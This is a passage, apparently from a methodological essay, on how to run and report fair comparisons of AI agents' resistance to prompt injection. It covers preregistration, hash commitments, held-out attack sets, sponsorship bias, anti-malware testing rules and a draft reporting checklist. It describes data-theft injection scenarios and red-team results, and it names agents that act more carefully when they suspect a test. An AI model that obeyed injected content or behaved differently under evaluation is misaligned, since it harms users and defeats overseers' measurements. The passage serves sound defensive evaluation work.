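4. Give the file to an auditor, or publish it once the attacks are no longer useful.
5. The auditor calculates the hash of the file and compares it with the posted one.

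If the two hashes match, the file existed when the tester posted the hash and has not changed since. Without the random number, a vendor who suspected that the tester was using a known benchmark could calculate that benchmark's hash and compare it with the posted one.

A matching hash does not show that the tester chose the attacks fairly. Suppose a tester privately tries 200 scenarios on two equally secure products. Each product fails 20 of them, including two that both fail. The tester then picks 72 scenarios, including the 18 that only product B failed and none that product A failed, and posts their hash. If the results are the same in the official test, the attack success rate is 0% against product A and 25% against product B, and the hash still matches.

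To prevent this, the tester can post the hash of all 200 scenarios and then choose the 72 at random. The registration would name a future public source of random numbers, such as a lottery draw, and the rule for turning the numbers into a selection. The two products would then face a fair sample of the 200, although the full set could still favour one product.

A hash also leaves these questions open:

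- **Did the tester post several hashes?** Someone could commit to five sets and later reveal the most favourable. A registry that lists all of a tester's entries under one name makes this easier to notice.
- **Did the tester run every scenario?** The report needs a result for each one. The tester can also keep a log in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and post the latest hash every day. Anyone who later deleted an attempt would break the chain, but the chain cannot reveal an attempt that the tester never logged.
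- **Had the developer seen the attacks?** A file can leak without changing, so its hash would still match.
- **Are the attacks any good?** A file of feeble attacks has a perfectly valid hash.

If the tester hashes each scenario separately, with its own random number, an auditor can ask to see ten scenarios chosen at random and check their hashes while the others stay secret. The tester can post the hash of an automated attacker's code and instructions in the same way.

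### A sample registration

The following plan is for a hypothetical comparison of two coding agents, A and B. It uses 240 scenarios with ten attempts each. If the correlation between attempts at the same scenario is 0.5, this gives about 80% power to distinguish an attack success rate of 10% from one of 5%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A single attempt succeeds less often against A than against B. |
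| Configurations | We will run only A and B, with the versions, settings and system prompts in the attached files. |
| Threat model | The attacker wants to steal data or money, controls one web page or email, and cannot see the agent's replies. |
| Source of attacks | Our staff developed 300 scenarios against a third company's model. Nobody has run them against A or B. We have posted their hash, and the lottery draw on 1 March will select 240. |
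| Adaptive attacker | An attack program, whose hash we have also posted, gets 50 tries at each of 40 further scenarios against each agent. We erase its memory between agents. |
| Stopping rule | We stop after 2,400 attempts per agent in the main test. Nobody calculates success rates before then. |
| Judge | A program checks whether data or money reached the attacker. Two people who do not know which agent they are judging read every success and 200 random failures per agent. A third settles disagreements. |
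| Primary measure | The average difference in success rate across the 240 scenarios, with a 95% interval calculated from the 240 differences. |
| Secondary measures | The share of scenarios breached at least once in ten attempts, results for the adaptive attacker, and the share of ordinary tasks completed. |
| Exclusions | We exclude an attempt only if the software fails before the agent reads the attack. We also report the result with all exclusions counted as successes. |
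| Decision | We call A more secure in the main test only if the whole interval favours A. |
| Publication | We publish the results within 60 days, whatever they are. |

The plan will sometimes need to change, for instance if a vendor updates its agent during testing. The tester should date the change, explain it and, if possible, make it before seeing any results. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, and they declared two outcomes they had added to their own study. Because journal editors missed so many undeclared changes, an agent report should include a table that lists each registered item beside what the testers did.

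### Held-out attacks

Registration and hashes limit what the tester can change, but the developer can still prepare for the attacks unless they are held out. If a developer studies an attack and then blocks it, retesting with it shows only that the fix works on that example. Testing with attacks the developer has never seen shows whether the improvement extends to others.

Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep held-out attack sets under controlled access, because developers eventually master any public test. Testing a commercial agent usually means sending the attacks through its vendor's servers, so the set remains held out only if the vendor does not study the logs. A set can also become less reliable even if the developer sees only scores, because a developer who submits 20 versions and releases the one with the best score has partly selected for luck on that set. The custodian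 can limit submissions and regularly replace some of the attacks.

Held-out attacks can also be too similar to those the developer has seen. Kaur's template therefore includes the attack success rate on families of attacks that are new to the system. Results on familiar and new attacks can differ greatly, as the detector PIGuard's results on two benchmarks showed.

Apollo Research's retest of auto mode shows that a held-out set can add useful evidence, but how useful depends on how the company reports the results. The two-week pilot used three datasets, which covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic concludes that the improvement extends to new attacks, but it reports only that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared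 and held-out sets combined, with no separate rate for the held-out set.

The shared attacks could account for much of that fall, because Anthropic had studied them and Apollo had picked them for having succeeded. Attacks picked for having succeeded tend to succeed less often when repeated, even if nothing changes, as happened in Jain and colleagues' replays.

Anthropic's wording suggests that "half" and "2%" describe the held-out set. Even so, the size of the improvement depends on how many held-out attacks the old classifier missed. If it missed 12%, the new one would miss 6% + 1.8%, or about 8%. If it missed only 4%, the new one would miss 2% + 1.9%, or about 3.9%, which is almost no improvement. The table shows two invented sets of counts that both fit everything Anthropic published.

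| Attacks missed | Case 1: before | Case 1: after | Case 2: before | Case 2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared set | 72 of 600 | 37 of 600 | 100 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Held-out set | 72 of 600 | 47 of 600 | 44 of 1,100 | 43 of 1,100 |
| Both sets | 144 of 1,200 (12%) | 84 of 1,200 (7%) | 144 of 1,200 (12%) | 84 of 1,200 (7%) |

In case 1, the new classifier catches 36 held-out attacks that the old one missed and misses 11 that the old one caught. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001, so the improvement extends to new attacks of the same kind. In case 2, the new classifier catches 22 held-out attacks that the old one missed and misses 21 that the old one caught, which is what random variation between runs would produce without any improvement. Case 1 may well be closer to the truth, but we can't confirm that from the published figures. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing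 the size of the held-out set and the number of attacks that each version of the classifier missed.

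## Who ran the test and what is published

Anthropic could publish those counts but isn't required to, and neither is any other company that pays for a test of its own product. A sponsor can also influence the result much earlier, by deciding what to compare and how. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from medicine.

### Sponsorship bias

Drug companies often pay for trials that compare their own drug with a rival's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) covers 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies. Two physicians read 30 abstracts from the sponsored trials, with drug names and doses masked, and judged that 27 favoured the sponsor's drug. The proportion was similar among peer-reviewed abstracts (19 of 21). When rival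 companies sponsored trials of the same two drugs, the conclusions contradicted each other.

A company can get such results without falsifying any data. In the mid-1990s, several studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. The manufacturer's trials used 2 to 6 mg or less, while its competitors' trials used higher doses, sometimes up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. The choice of patients could also affect the results, because risperidone had been in use for over five years when newer drugs arrived, and reports seldom stated whether the trials had excluded patients whom it had already failed to help. A sponsor could also choose an outcome that favored its drug, such as weight gain when its own drug was known to cause little and the rival a lot.

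Heres and colleagues had no proof that these choices changed any result, and they saw no deliberate attempt to mislead readers. A sponsor's claim may also be true. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants, and its results supported two of the three claims in the 2006 title. Olanzapine beat risperidone and risperidone beat quetiapine, but quetiapine did not beat olanzapine.

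The pattern extends beyond antipsychotics. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers, found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer of a drug or device reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). They also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, though the evidence for this was weaker. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better at blinding, so the reviewers conclude that those checks cannot explain the bias. Companies may also tend to fund trials they expect to favour their products, which would raise the figures even if every trial were fair.

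A security report could have enough attempts, an accurate judge and a preregistered analysis, and still favour its sponsor because the sponsor chose the question. This makes it harder to write a reporting standard. The table shows what such choices might look like in a comparison of agents.

| Choice | In a drug trial | In an agent comparison | In the August comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | A drug with a known weakness | An outdated version of the rival agent | The latest public versions on 17 July, although OpenAI updated Auto-review before Anthropic published |
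| Dose | Too much or too little of the rival drug | A weaker setting for the rival agent | Codex at "max" effort and Claude Code at "high", with unknown effect |
| Patients | People whom the rival drug has already failed | Attacks from a source that suits the sponsor | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, which could favour either side |
| Outcome | A side effect the rival drug is known to cause | A type of attack the sponsor's agent already resists | Indirect prompt injection, at which Claude models already did well |

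Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Anthropic employees co-wrote the paper that reported this result in March 2026, so Anthropic had good reason to expect a win in August. The earlier result makes the August one more believable, but neither shows how the products compare on attacks that Anthropic had less reason to choose.

Heres and colleagues suggest avoiding unfair doses by asking the competitor to recommend one. An agent tester could similarly ask each vendor which settings to use, and report the answer or the lack of one. Anthropic's post does not mention asking OpenAI for recommended settings.

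Excluding companies from testing altogether would have a drawback. Heres and colleagues found that sponsored trials often had better methods than independent ones, some of which were very small. The nine trials without company funding had between nine and 113 patients per group. Agent testing has a similar imbalance. Trajectory Labs had the budget for 720 attempts per configuration, while Johann Rehberger, working without a sponsor, reported a few attempts.

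A tester can also have interests in the result even when no single company pays for the test. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the Arena, and Dziemian and colleagues include employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Google has no author on the paper, and attacks on its Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate. Gray Swan, which ran the contest, sells red-teaming and monitoring products, and Dziemian's announcement of the results ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Readers can weigh these interests only because the organisers disclosed them. These interests do not suggest that the ranking is wrong. The participants did not know which model they were attacking, and models from Amazon, which helped design the contest, did badly in the transfer test.

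### Lessons from anti-malware testing

Makers of antivirus software have faced the same problems for longer. Their products change constantly, rely partly on the vendor's servers, and compete on small differences in detection rates. Controversies over published tests led the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and test labs, to write a common protocol, according to *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* (Jacob, 2017). AMTSO published the full rules in *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), version 1.2. Labs still use the protocol. For example, AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) refers to version 1.3.

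Under the 2019 rules, the tester notifies every vendor at least five business days before the test begins. The notice includes a plan that covers the test's purpose, product versions, configurations, scoring and source of malware samples. A vendor can ask the tester to leave its product out, but the tester may refuse. The right to refuse matters because letting products that are likely to do badly withdraw will make the remaining products look better than they should.

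Every vendor in the test can become a "participant" at no extra charge. Participants may check how the tester configured their product and publish comments on the results. The tester may reply once. In return, participants disclose conflicts of interest and any difference between the product under test and the one customers get. The second disclosure is meant to prevent vendors from submitting a "golden sample", a version tuned for the test and never sold. An agent vendor could do something similar by routing a known tester's account to a stricter safeguard. An agent tester should therefore buy access anonymously where the law and the terms allow it.

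The final report has to state:

- who funded the test, and any material conflicts of interest
- whether the company that commissioned the test supplied or selected any samples
- which other services the tester sells to vendors
- how the tester obtained the products and licences
- the product versions, the dates and a detailed method.

The August post covers the funding, the program versions and part of the method. It does not describe Trajectory Labs' other business with either company or any invitation to OpenAI to comment.

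The AMTSO rules have weaknesses that agent testers should avoid copying. A lab may let only paying clients dispute results, so other vendors cannot get errors corrected, although the lab must disclose this difference beside the scores. If a lab withdraws a test from AMTSO's process and never publishes it, AMTSO removes the test's notice and plan from its website, along with the public evidence that the test existed. AMTSO also states that compliance does not guarantee accurate results.

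Perhaps few vendors use the rights they are offered. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists two vendors as participants and six as "included".

The protocol did not end the disputes. In 2017 the security company CrowdStrike went to court to stop the test lab NSS Labs from publishing results for its product, but a judge refused to block publication. The following year NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO, alleging that they had conspired to obstruct independent testing. Vendors had a strong influence on the protocol. Of the 15 people in the working group behind the 2019 version, ten worked for security vendors and two for test labs.

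Some software licences contain DeWitt clauses, which forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's permission. They are named after the computer scientist David DeWitt, whose 1980s database benchmarks displeased Oracle. AMTSO bars participants from interfering with a tester's use of legally obtained products, but a vendor that interferes risks little more than losing its participant status. Agent vendors have even more power over testers, because they can disable a commercial agent by closing the tester's account. A report should therefore quote any licence term that limited the test or its publication.

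### What embedded evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators study the risks of each company's models rather than compare how well the companies' agents resist attack, but their agreements with the companies show what AI companies will let an outsider publish.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, though it can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal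 AI Tools* (2026).

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

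Redactions are not always so extensive. METR stated that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside four companies, notes every omission important to the conclusions. The difference may come from the subject, since details of how a company speeds up its research are worth a lot to competitors.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will have six people at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week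 review of the company's internal alignment tests.

Critics doubt that these arrangements give evaluators enough independence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of the promise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close ties to Anthropic, and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic wishes. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some METR staff.

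Most of the value of a security comparison is in its evidence. If an evaluator says that one agent is more secure but redacts the counts and the method, readers learn no more than they would from an advertisement, unless they trust the evaluator. Still, an evaluator who can publish an unfavorable conclusion without the evidence is better than one who can publish neither.

Sponsors of commissioned tests could easily give testers the right METR has to describe redactions. A report could then state, for example: "Vendor A paid for this test. It agreed before testing that we could publish any result, and it removed nothing on which our conclusions depend." The August post has no such statement, and it does not say whether Trajectory Labs could have published a result in which Codex won or whether Anthropic commissioned other comparisons that it has not released. The tester and the sponsor should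 sign such terms before the first attempt, when neither knows whom the terms will help.

### Releasing the attacks

Readers depend less on a tester's independence if they can check the work themselves. If the attacks are published, another team can see whether they are realistic, examine the judge's decisions and repeat the test. But criminals can use published attacks, and developers can train against them.

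The Agent Red Teaming competition shows both dangers. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou described how participants made more than two million attempts over a month to attack agents built on models from ten developers. They caused about 60,000 violations of the agents' policies, and every agent failed. An attack that worked on one model worked on others 15 to 50% of the time, depending on the model, so a published attack may endanger products that were never tested. Zou also warned that fixed benchmarks give developers a false sense of security. Claude models later scored close to the maximum on the benchmark that grew out of this competition, perhaps partly because its attacks had become familiar.

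*Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, an essay from the research group TAIRC, supports withholding the exact text of attacks but notes that vendors and institutions have sometimes used security as an excuse to suppress embarrassing results. A tester can choose among several compromises between full publication and secrecy.

| Option | Who can check the attacks | Main weakness |
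|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | Attackers and developers get the attacks at once |
| Delayed release | Anyone, but later | The products may have changed by then, and some attacks may still work |
| Private test server | Only its operator, although others can submit agents | Readers have to trust the operator's choice of attacks |
| Deposit with a third party | The third party | The third party may lack the time or the incentive to check |
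| Samples and summary statistics | Anyone, for the samples only | The samples may not be typical |

The organisers of the Arena published the test environments and the judging system, but only 95 of the successful attacks. The British and American government institutes received the full data. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models with publicly downloadable weights. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark on a model.

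This policy protects users well, but it leaves the public sample nearly useless for checking the ranking. The organisers chose the 95 attacks in the sample because they had worked on a Qwen model but had not transferred to any closed model. Anyone who reruns them on the closed models should therefore see almost no successes, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would look equally secure. To check that Gemini is much easier to attack, a reader has to rely on Gray Swan or one of the two institutes.

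The policy also affects later comparisons, because some developers will have seen more of the attacks than others. A participating developer receives more examples to train on if more attacks succeeded against its models, and a developer that did not take part receives none. AMTSO treats a product's earlier exposure to test samples as relevant to fairness, and an agent report should state which vendors have received which attacks. Gray Swan plans to collect new attacks every quarter, which would reduce the problem if the tester uses only the new ones for comparisons.

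A private test server is a more reliable way to keep attacks hidden from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which NIST announced on 27 July 2026. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them on data that the developers cannot see. Researchers can also contribute a dataset, and NIST will run leading models on it and send back a comparison. NIST warns against treating results from the first small group of datasets as a prediction of performance in every real use.

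The NIST programme does not yet test agent security, since its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. To test it, NIST would have to run each agent's whole configuration without sending the attacks back to the vendor. Participation is voluntary, so a vendor that expects to do badly can decline. For products on public sale, the AMTSO rule that lets testers include an unwilling vendor would solve this problem.

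For a comparison like the one in August, depositing the full set of attacks with a government institute and releasing it later would probably work best. The institute could rerun a random selection soon after the test, and a hash posted beforehand would show that the tester had not swapped the file. Before the public release, the tester should run every attack against current products and hold back those that still succeed. If there are any, the tester should state in the report how many were held back and from which scenarios, because attacks that vendors have failed to fix are unlikely to be typical.

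### What testers can almost always publish

Most of the information readers need does not reveal how an attack works. A results table might contain the entry "Scenario 31, payment fraud, browser: A 0 of 10, B 7 of 10". A criminal would learn from this that B is vulnerable to some kind of payment fraud, which the overall success rate already suggested. For the August comparison, 72 such rows would show how the successes were spread, which Anthropic's totals leave unclear.

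Testers can nearly always publish the following:

- the number of successes and attempts for each scenario and configuration, with the type of harm
- the model and program versions, settings, tools, permissions and test dates
- the judge's rules, its error counts and the extent of human checking
- the attackers' budget, knowledge and experience
- the number of runs excluded, with reasons
- the tests that failed technically, produced no clear answer or favoured the other product.

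If a vendor keeps its system prompt secret, the tester can publish a hash of it instead. The tester can remove attack text quoted in a judging rule but keep the rule. If a scenario's name would reveal an unrepaired flaw, the tester can use a number and add the name later. None of these exceptions justifies leaving out the counts.

Sponsors have most reason to omit the last item. The TAIRC essay recommends keeping failed attacks, false alarms, malformed cases and disagreements between evaluators in the record, because removing them can make a defence look more reliable than it was. It proposes a public report, a restricted technical record with the exact attacks and full transcripts, and, where necessary, a separate package that lets the vendor reproduce and repair the problem. Under this proposal, the public report would disclose every serious failure, the version affected, whether the evaluators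 reproduced the failure, and whether the vendor has fixed it, so a tester couldn't use the restricted record to hide a bad result.

### Notice to the vendor

Testers should notify vendors before the test and again before publication. The first notice lets vendors point out a wrong setting while the tester can still correct it. AMTSO also expects the tester to contact the vendor if something looks badly wrong during the test, such as a detection rate that drops from 90% one month to 0% the next. An agent that suddenly fails every ordinary task would be a similar warning sign.

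Advance notice gives a vendor the chance to prepare for the test. AMTSO prohibits vendors from changing a product with the specific intent of influencing a test but allows routine updates, and outsiders can rarely tell the two apart. Agent testers can reduce this problem by announcing the type of attack but not the scenarios, giving a range of start dates, and recording the product version before the notice goes out. If an agent improves sharply between the notice and the test, the report can give both results.

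Before publication, the vendor needs enough detail to reproduce the successful attacks and protect its users. The tester should set the publication date when it sends these details, so that a slow reply cannot delay an unfavourable result indefinitely. Both vendors should get their own results on the same day, because a sponsor that sees the results first has time to fix its product and write its announcement before its rival learns of them. Anthropic does not say in its post whether OpenAI received the attacks that had succeeded against Auto-review.

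Vendors may dispute that a finding is a flaw, as Anthropic did when it told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. The tester can publish the vendor's reply next to the result, as AMTSO does with its commentaries. If the vendor fixes the product before publication, the tester should still report the original success rate for the version it tested and add the retest as a separate result, because only the original rate was measured before the vendor had seen the attacks.

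## Reporting checklists and who could enforce them

Testers may forget to disclose details that readers need, and sponsors may prefer to leave some out. Medical researchers have tried to solve both problems with a checklist called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). Its history suggests that a checklist for agent comparisons would help, but mainly if somebody checks the answers.

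### What CONSORT asks for

CONSORT lists the facts that a report of a randomised trial should contain. It first appeared in 1996 and was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. For the 2025 revision, 317 people rated proposed changes in an online survey before 30 experts met to discuss them (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *CONSORT 2025 statement*).

The current version has 30 items. Authors have to report, for example, which outcomes they planned to measure, how they chose the sample size, who knew which patients were getting which treatment, and the size of the effect with its confidence interval. The 2025 revision added seven items. One covers the treatment each group actually received, which may differ from the plan. Others cover missing data, access to data and code, and the authors' financial interests.

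A trial report that follows CONSORT also includes a flow diagram showing how many patients were assigned to each treatment, how many received it, how many dropped out and why, and how many were in the final analysis. A claim that 45 of 50 patients recovered would look much weaker if the diagram showed that another 50 had left because of side effects.

Every item on the checklist is about what researchers report, so if everyone in a trial knew who was getting which drug, the researchers can satisfy the item on blinding by saying so. Hopewell and colleagues quote the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". They warn against using the checklist to grade a trial's quality, but they expect clear reports to expose poor trials and the checklist to remind researchers of issues to consider when designing a trial.

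### Whether CONSORT worked

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It compared journals that did and did not endorse CONSORT on 27 measures of complete reporting. The endorsing journals did better on 25, and five of these differences were significant at the 1% level. Trial reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61) to describe allocation concealment, which means keeping the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next.

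None of those evaluations was an experiment, so better journals may simply have been more likely to endorse CONSORT. Three of the review's five authors disclosed that they led the CONSORT group. A later review of nine reporting guidelines could not establish whether endorsement helps, according to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*.

Clinical trial reports have improved over time but still omit a great deal. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used a language model to check 21,041 trial reports against CONSORT. The share of items reported rose from 27% in 1966–1990 to 57% in 2010–2024. Over the whole period, only 16.1% of articles described allocation concealment and 2.2% said where to find the protocol. Those two figures include articles published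 before CONSORT existed, and the analysis covered only the main article for each trial. Human reviewers judged 81% of a sample of the model's assessments fully correct.

Smaller studies also found large gaps. *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* reports that 127 trials covered an average of 52.4% of checklist items, ranging from 8.6% to 86.1%. In *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion*, 76.6% of articles had a flow diagram, but only 55.0% gave the full numbers with reasons for leaving infants out.

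One likely cause is that journals recommend CONSORT without requiring it. A survey of 62 kidney journals, cited in *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis*, found that 17.7% required authors to follow it. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* reports that six of 43 family medicine journals did.

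Randomised experiments give better evidence about what works. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important CONSORT items that authors often report badly. The published papers adequately reported 69.3% of those items with the email and 66.6% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (95% interval −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points). In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) built the items into writing templates and also found no reliable improvement.

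Direct checking did better in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, a trial by Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020). A researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight core items in each manuscript and sent the authors specific requests for whatever was missing. Those manuscripts had an average of 7.0 adequate items, compared with 5.7 after ordinary peer review. The size of the benefit is uncertain (adjusted difference 1.43 items, 95% interval 0.31 to 2.58) because the trial included only 24 manuscripts from one journal. Each check took an average of 87 minutes.

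### Guidance for AI evaluations

AI researchers have begun to write similar guidance, but none of the main documents covers claims that one agent is more secure than another.

The most general checklist is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance for automated tests of language models and agents. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton researchers, says the draft asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. The draft also suggests publishing results for each test item, which would have answered several questions about the August comparison. But it mainly covers what models can do, not how well they withstand an attacker. The Princeton group also wanted it to recommend reporting worst-case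 results and the severity of failures. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document excludes red-team testing, agentic evaluations and the interpretation of results, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. At the Seoul meeting where members marked its completion, they were still discussing open questions about evaluating agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

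The network advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also advises them to use the same scoring rules and graders for every model, so that any difference in scores comes from the models' outputs. This is not enough for a security comparison, because the same grader can make different errors on different products.

Two other documents are narrower. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, lists what developers should disclose about tests of a model's dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Its form is close to what agent security needs, but it covers the help a model could give a malicious user rather than attacks on an innocent user's agent. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, is mainly for people who build benchmarks. Its items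 cover whether the tasks test the intended ability and whether the scoring recognises success. A vendor could run a benchmark that meets every item and still test its rival at a weaker setting.

NIST is also working on agents specifically. In early 2026, NIST's CAISI asked companies how they measure agent security, MeriTalk reported. In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) replied that researchers had not agreed on how to measure agents' reliability beyond accuracy, and asked NIST to develop standard protocols.

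On 9 November, NIST published a draft classification of attacks and defences by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It focuses on agents, and comments are open until 18 December, according to a bulletin from NIST (2026). The draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. That could help testers describe their threat models, but a vocabulary does not tell them what to disclose about a comparison. A second draft followed on 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It concerns uplift, or how much a system improves people's ability to do something. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence.)

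### A draft checklist for agent comparisons

The checklist below collects the main recommendations from the preceding sections.

| Item | What the report states | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The attacker, the kind of scenario and the measure of success, in one sentence | Readers apply the result to attackers or tasks outside the test |
| 2. Configurations | Model and program versions, effort, system prompt or its hash, tools, permissions, safeguards and test dates | A difference in settings passes for a difference between products |
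| 3. Success criterion | The rule for success, including partial successes and attempts in which the agent stops early | The tester picks the rule that favours one product |
| 4. Judge | Who or what applied the rule, with counts of missed successes and false positives for each configuration | A judge that errs more on one product creates or hides a gap |
| 5. Flow of attempts | The numbers planned, run, excluded and judged, and the number in which the agent met the attack | Attacks that never reached the agent count as attacks it resisted |
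| 6. Test awareness | How the tester looked for signs that the agent suspected a test, and how often they appeared | An agent that is more careful during tests looks too secure |
| 7. Results by scenario | Successes and attempts for each scenario, with the type of harm | An average hides attacks that always work or do the most damage |
| 8. Uncertainty | An interval for the difference that allows for repeated runs, and an upper limit for any rate of zero | Chance passes for a real difference, or a small clean test for security |
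| 9. Source of attacks | The system used to develop the attacks, and whether either vendor had seen them | Attacks that suit one product look neutral |
| 10. Attacker's effort | Queries, hours, money, skill and knowledge | A weak attack passes for a strong defence |
| 11. Positive control | How often the same attacks beat a configuration known to be vulnerable | A test too weak to find flaws reports none |
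| 12. Utility | The share of ordinary tasks each agent completed, and its false alarms | An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score |
| 13. Plan | The plan's date, the reason for the sample size, any later changes, and every configuration tested | The tester reports only the comparisons that came out well |
| 14. Funding and control | Who paid, who could change or block the report, and whether both vendors could comment | The sponsor shapes the question or buries a bad result |
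| 15. Withheld evidence | What the tester kept back, why, and who can check it | Secrecy about attacks hides weak evidence |

Many of these items have a counterpart in CONSORT, but the items on the source of the attacks and the attacker's effort do not, because a drug trial has no opponent who chooses how to attack.

The flow diagram can become a table with one column for each configuration, as in this example with invented numbers.

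| Stage | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts planned | 720 | 720 |
| Not started (account reached its usage limit) | 0 | 12 |
| Attempts run | 720 | 708 |
| Excluded (software failed before the agent read the attack) | 8 | 48 |
| Agent never met the attack | 40 | 180 |
| Agent met the attack | 672 | 480 |
| Verdict: unclear | 6 | 18 |
| Verdict: attack failed | 630 | 426 |
| Verdict: attack succeeded | 36 | 36 |

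Attacks succeeded 36 times against each agent, so a vendor could divide by the number of planned attempts and report 5% for both. Among attempts in which the agent encountered the attack, the rates are 5.4% and 7.5%. Readers would expect both agents to lose similar numbers of attempts because they faced the same scenarios, so the gap between 40 and 180 lost attempts needs an explanation. Agent B may have recognised danger earlier, read fewer pages, or run in a faulty set-up.

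### Scoring the August 2026 announcement

The scores below apply to the comparison between Claude Code and Codex, not to the other tests in the same post. "Partly" means Anthropic published at least one of the facts an item requires. "No" means the post gives none of them, although Trajectory Labs may well have recorded them.

| Item | Score | What the post discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Partly | The kind of attack and the success rates, but not what population the 72 scenarios represent |
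| 2. Configurations | Partly | Program versions, effort settings, modes and the shared browser tools, but not system prompts, exact model versions or test dates |
| 3. Success criterion | Partly | The kinds of harm that count, but not how the tester treated partial successes or early stops |
| 4. Judge | No | Nothing |
| 5. Flow of attempts | Partly | 72 scenarios with ten attempts each, but no exclusions or count of attacks that reached the agent |
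| 6. Test awareness | No | Nothing |
| 7. Results by scenario | No | Only a split between text and browser tasks |
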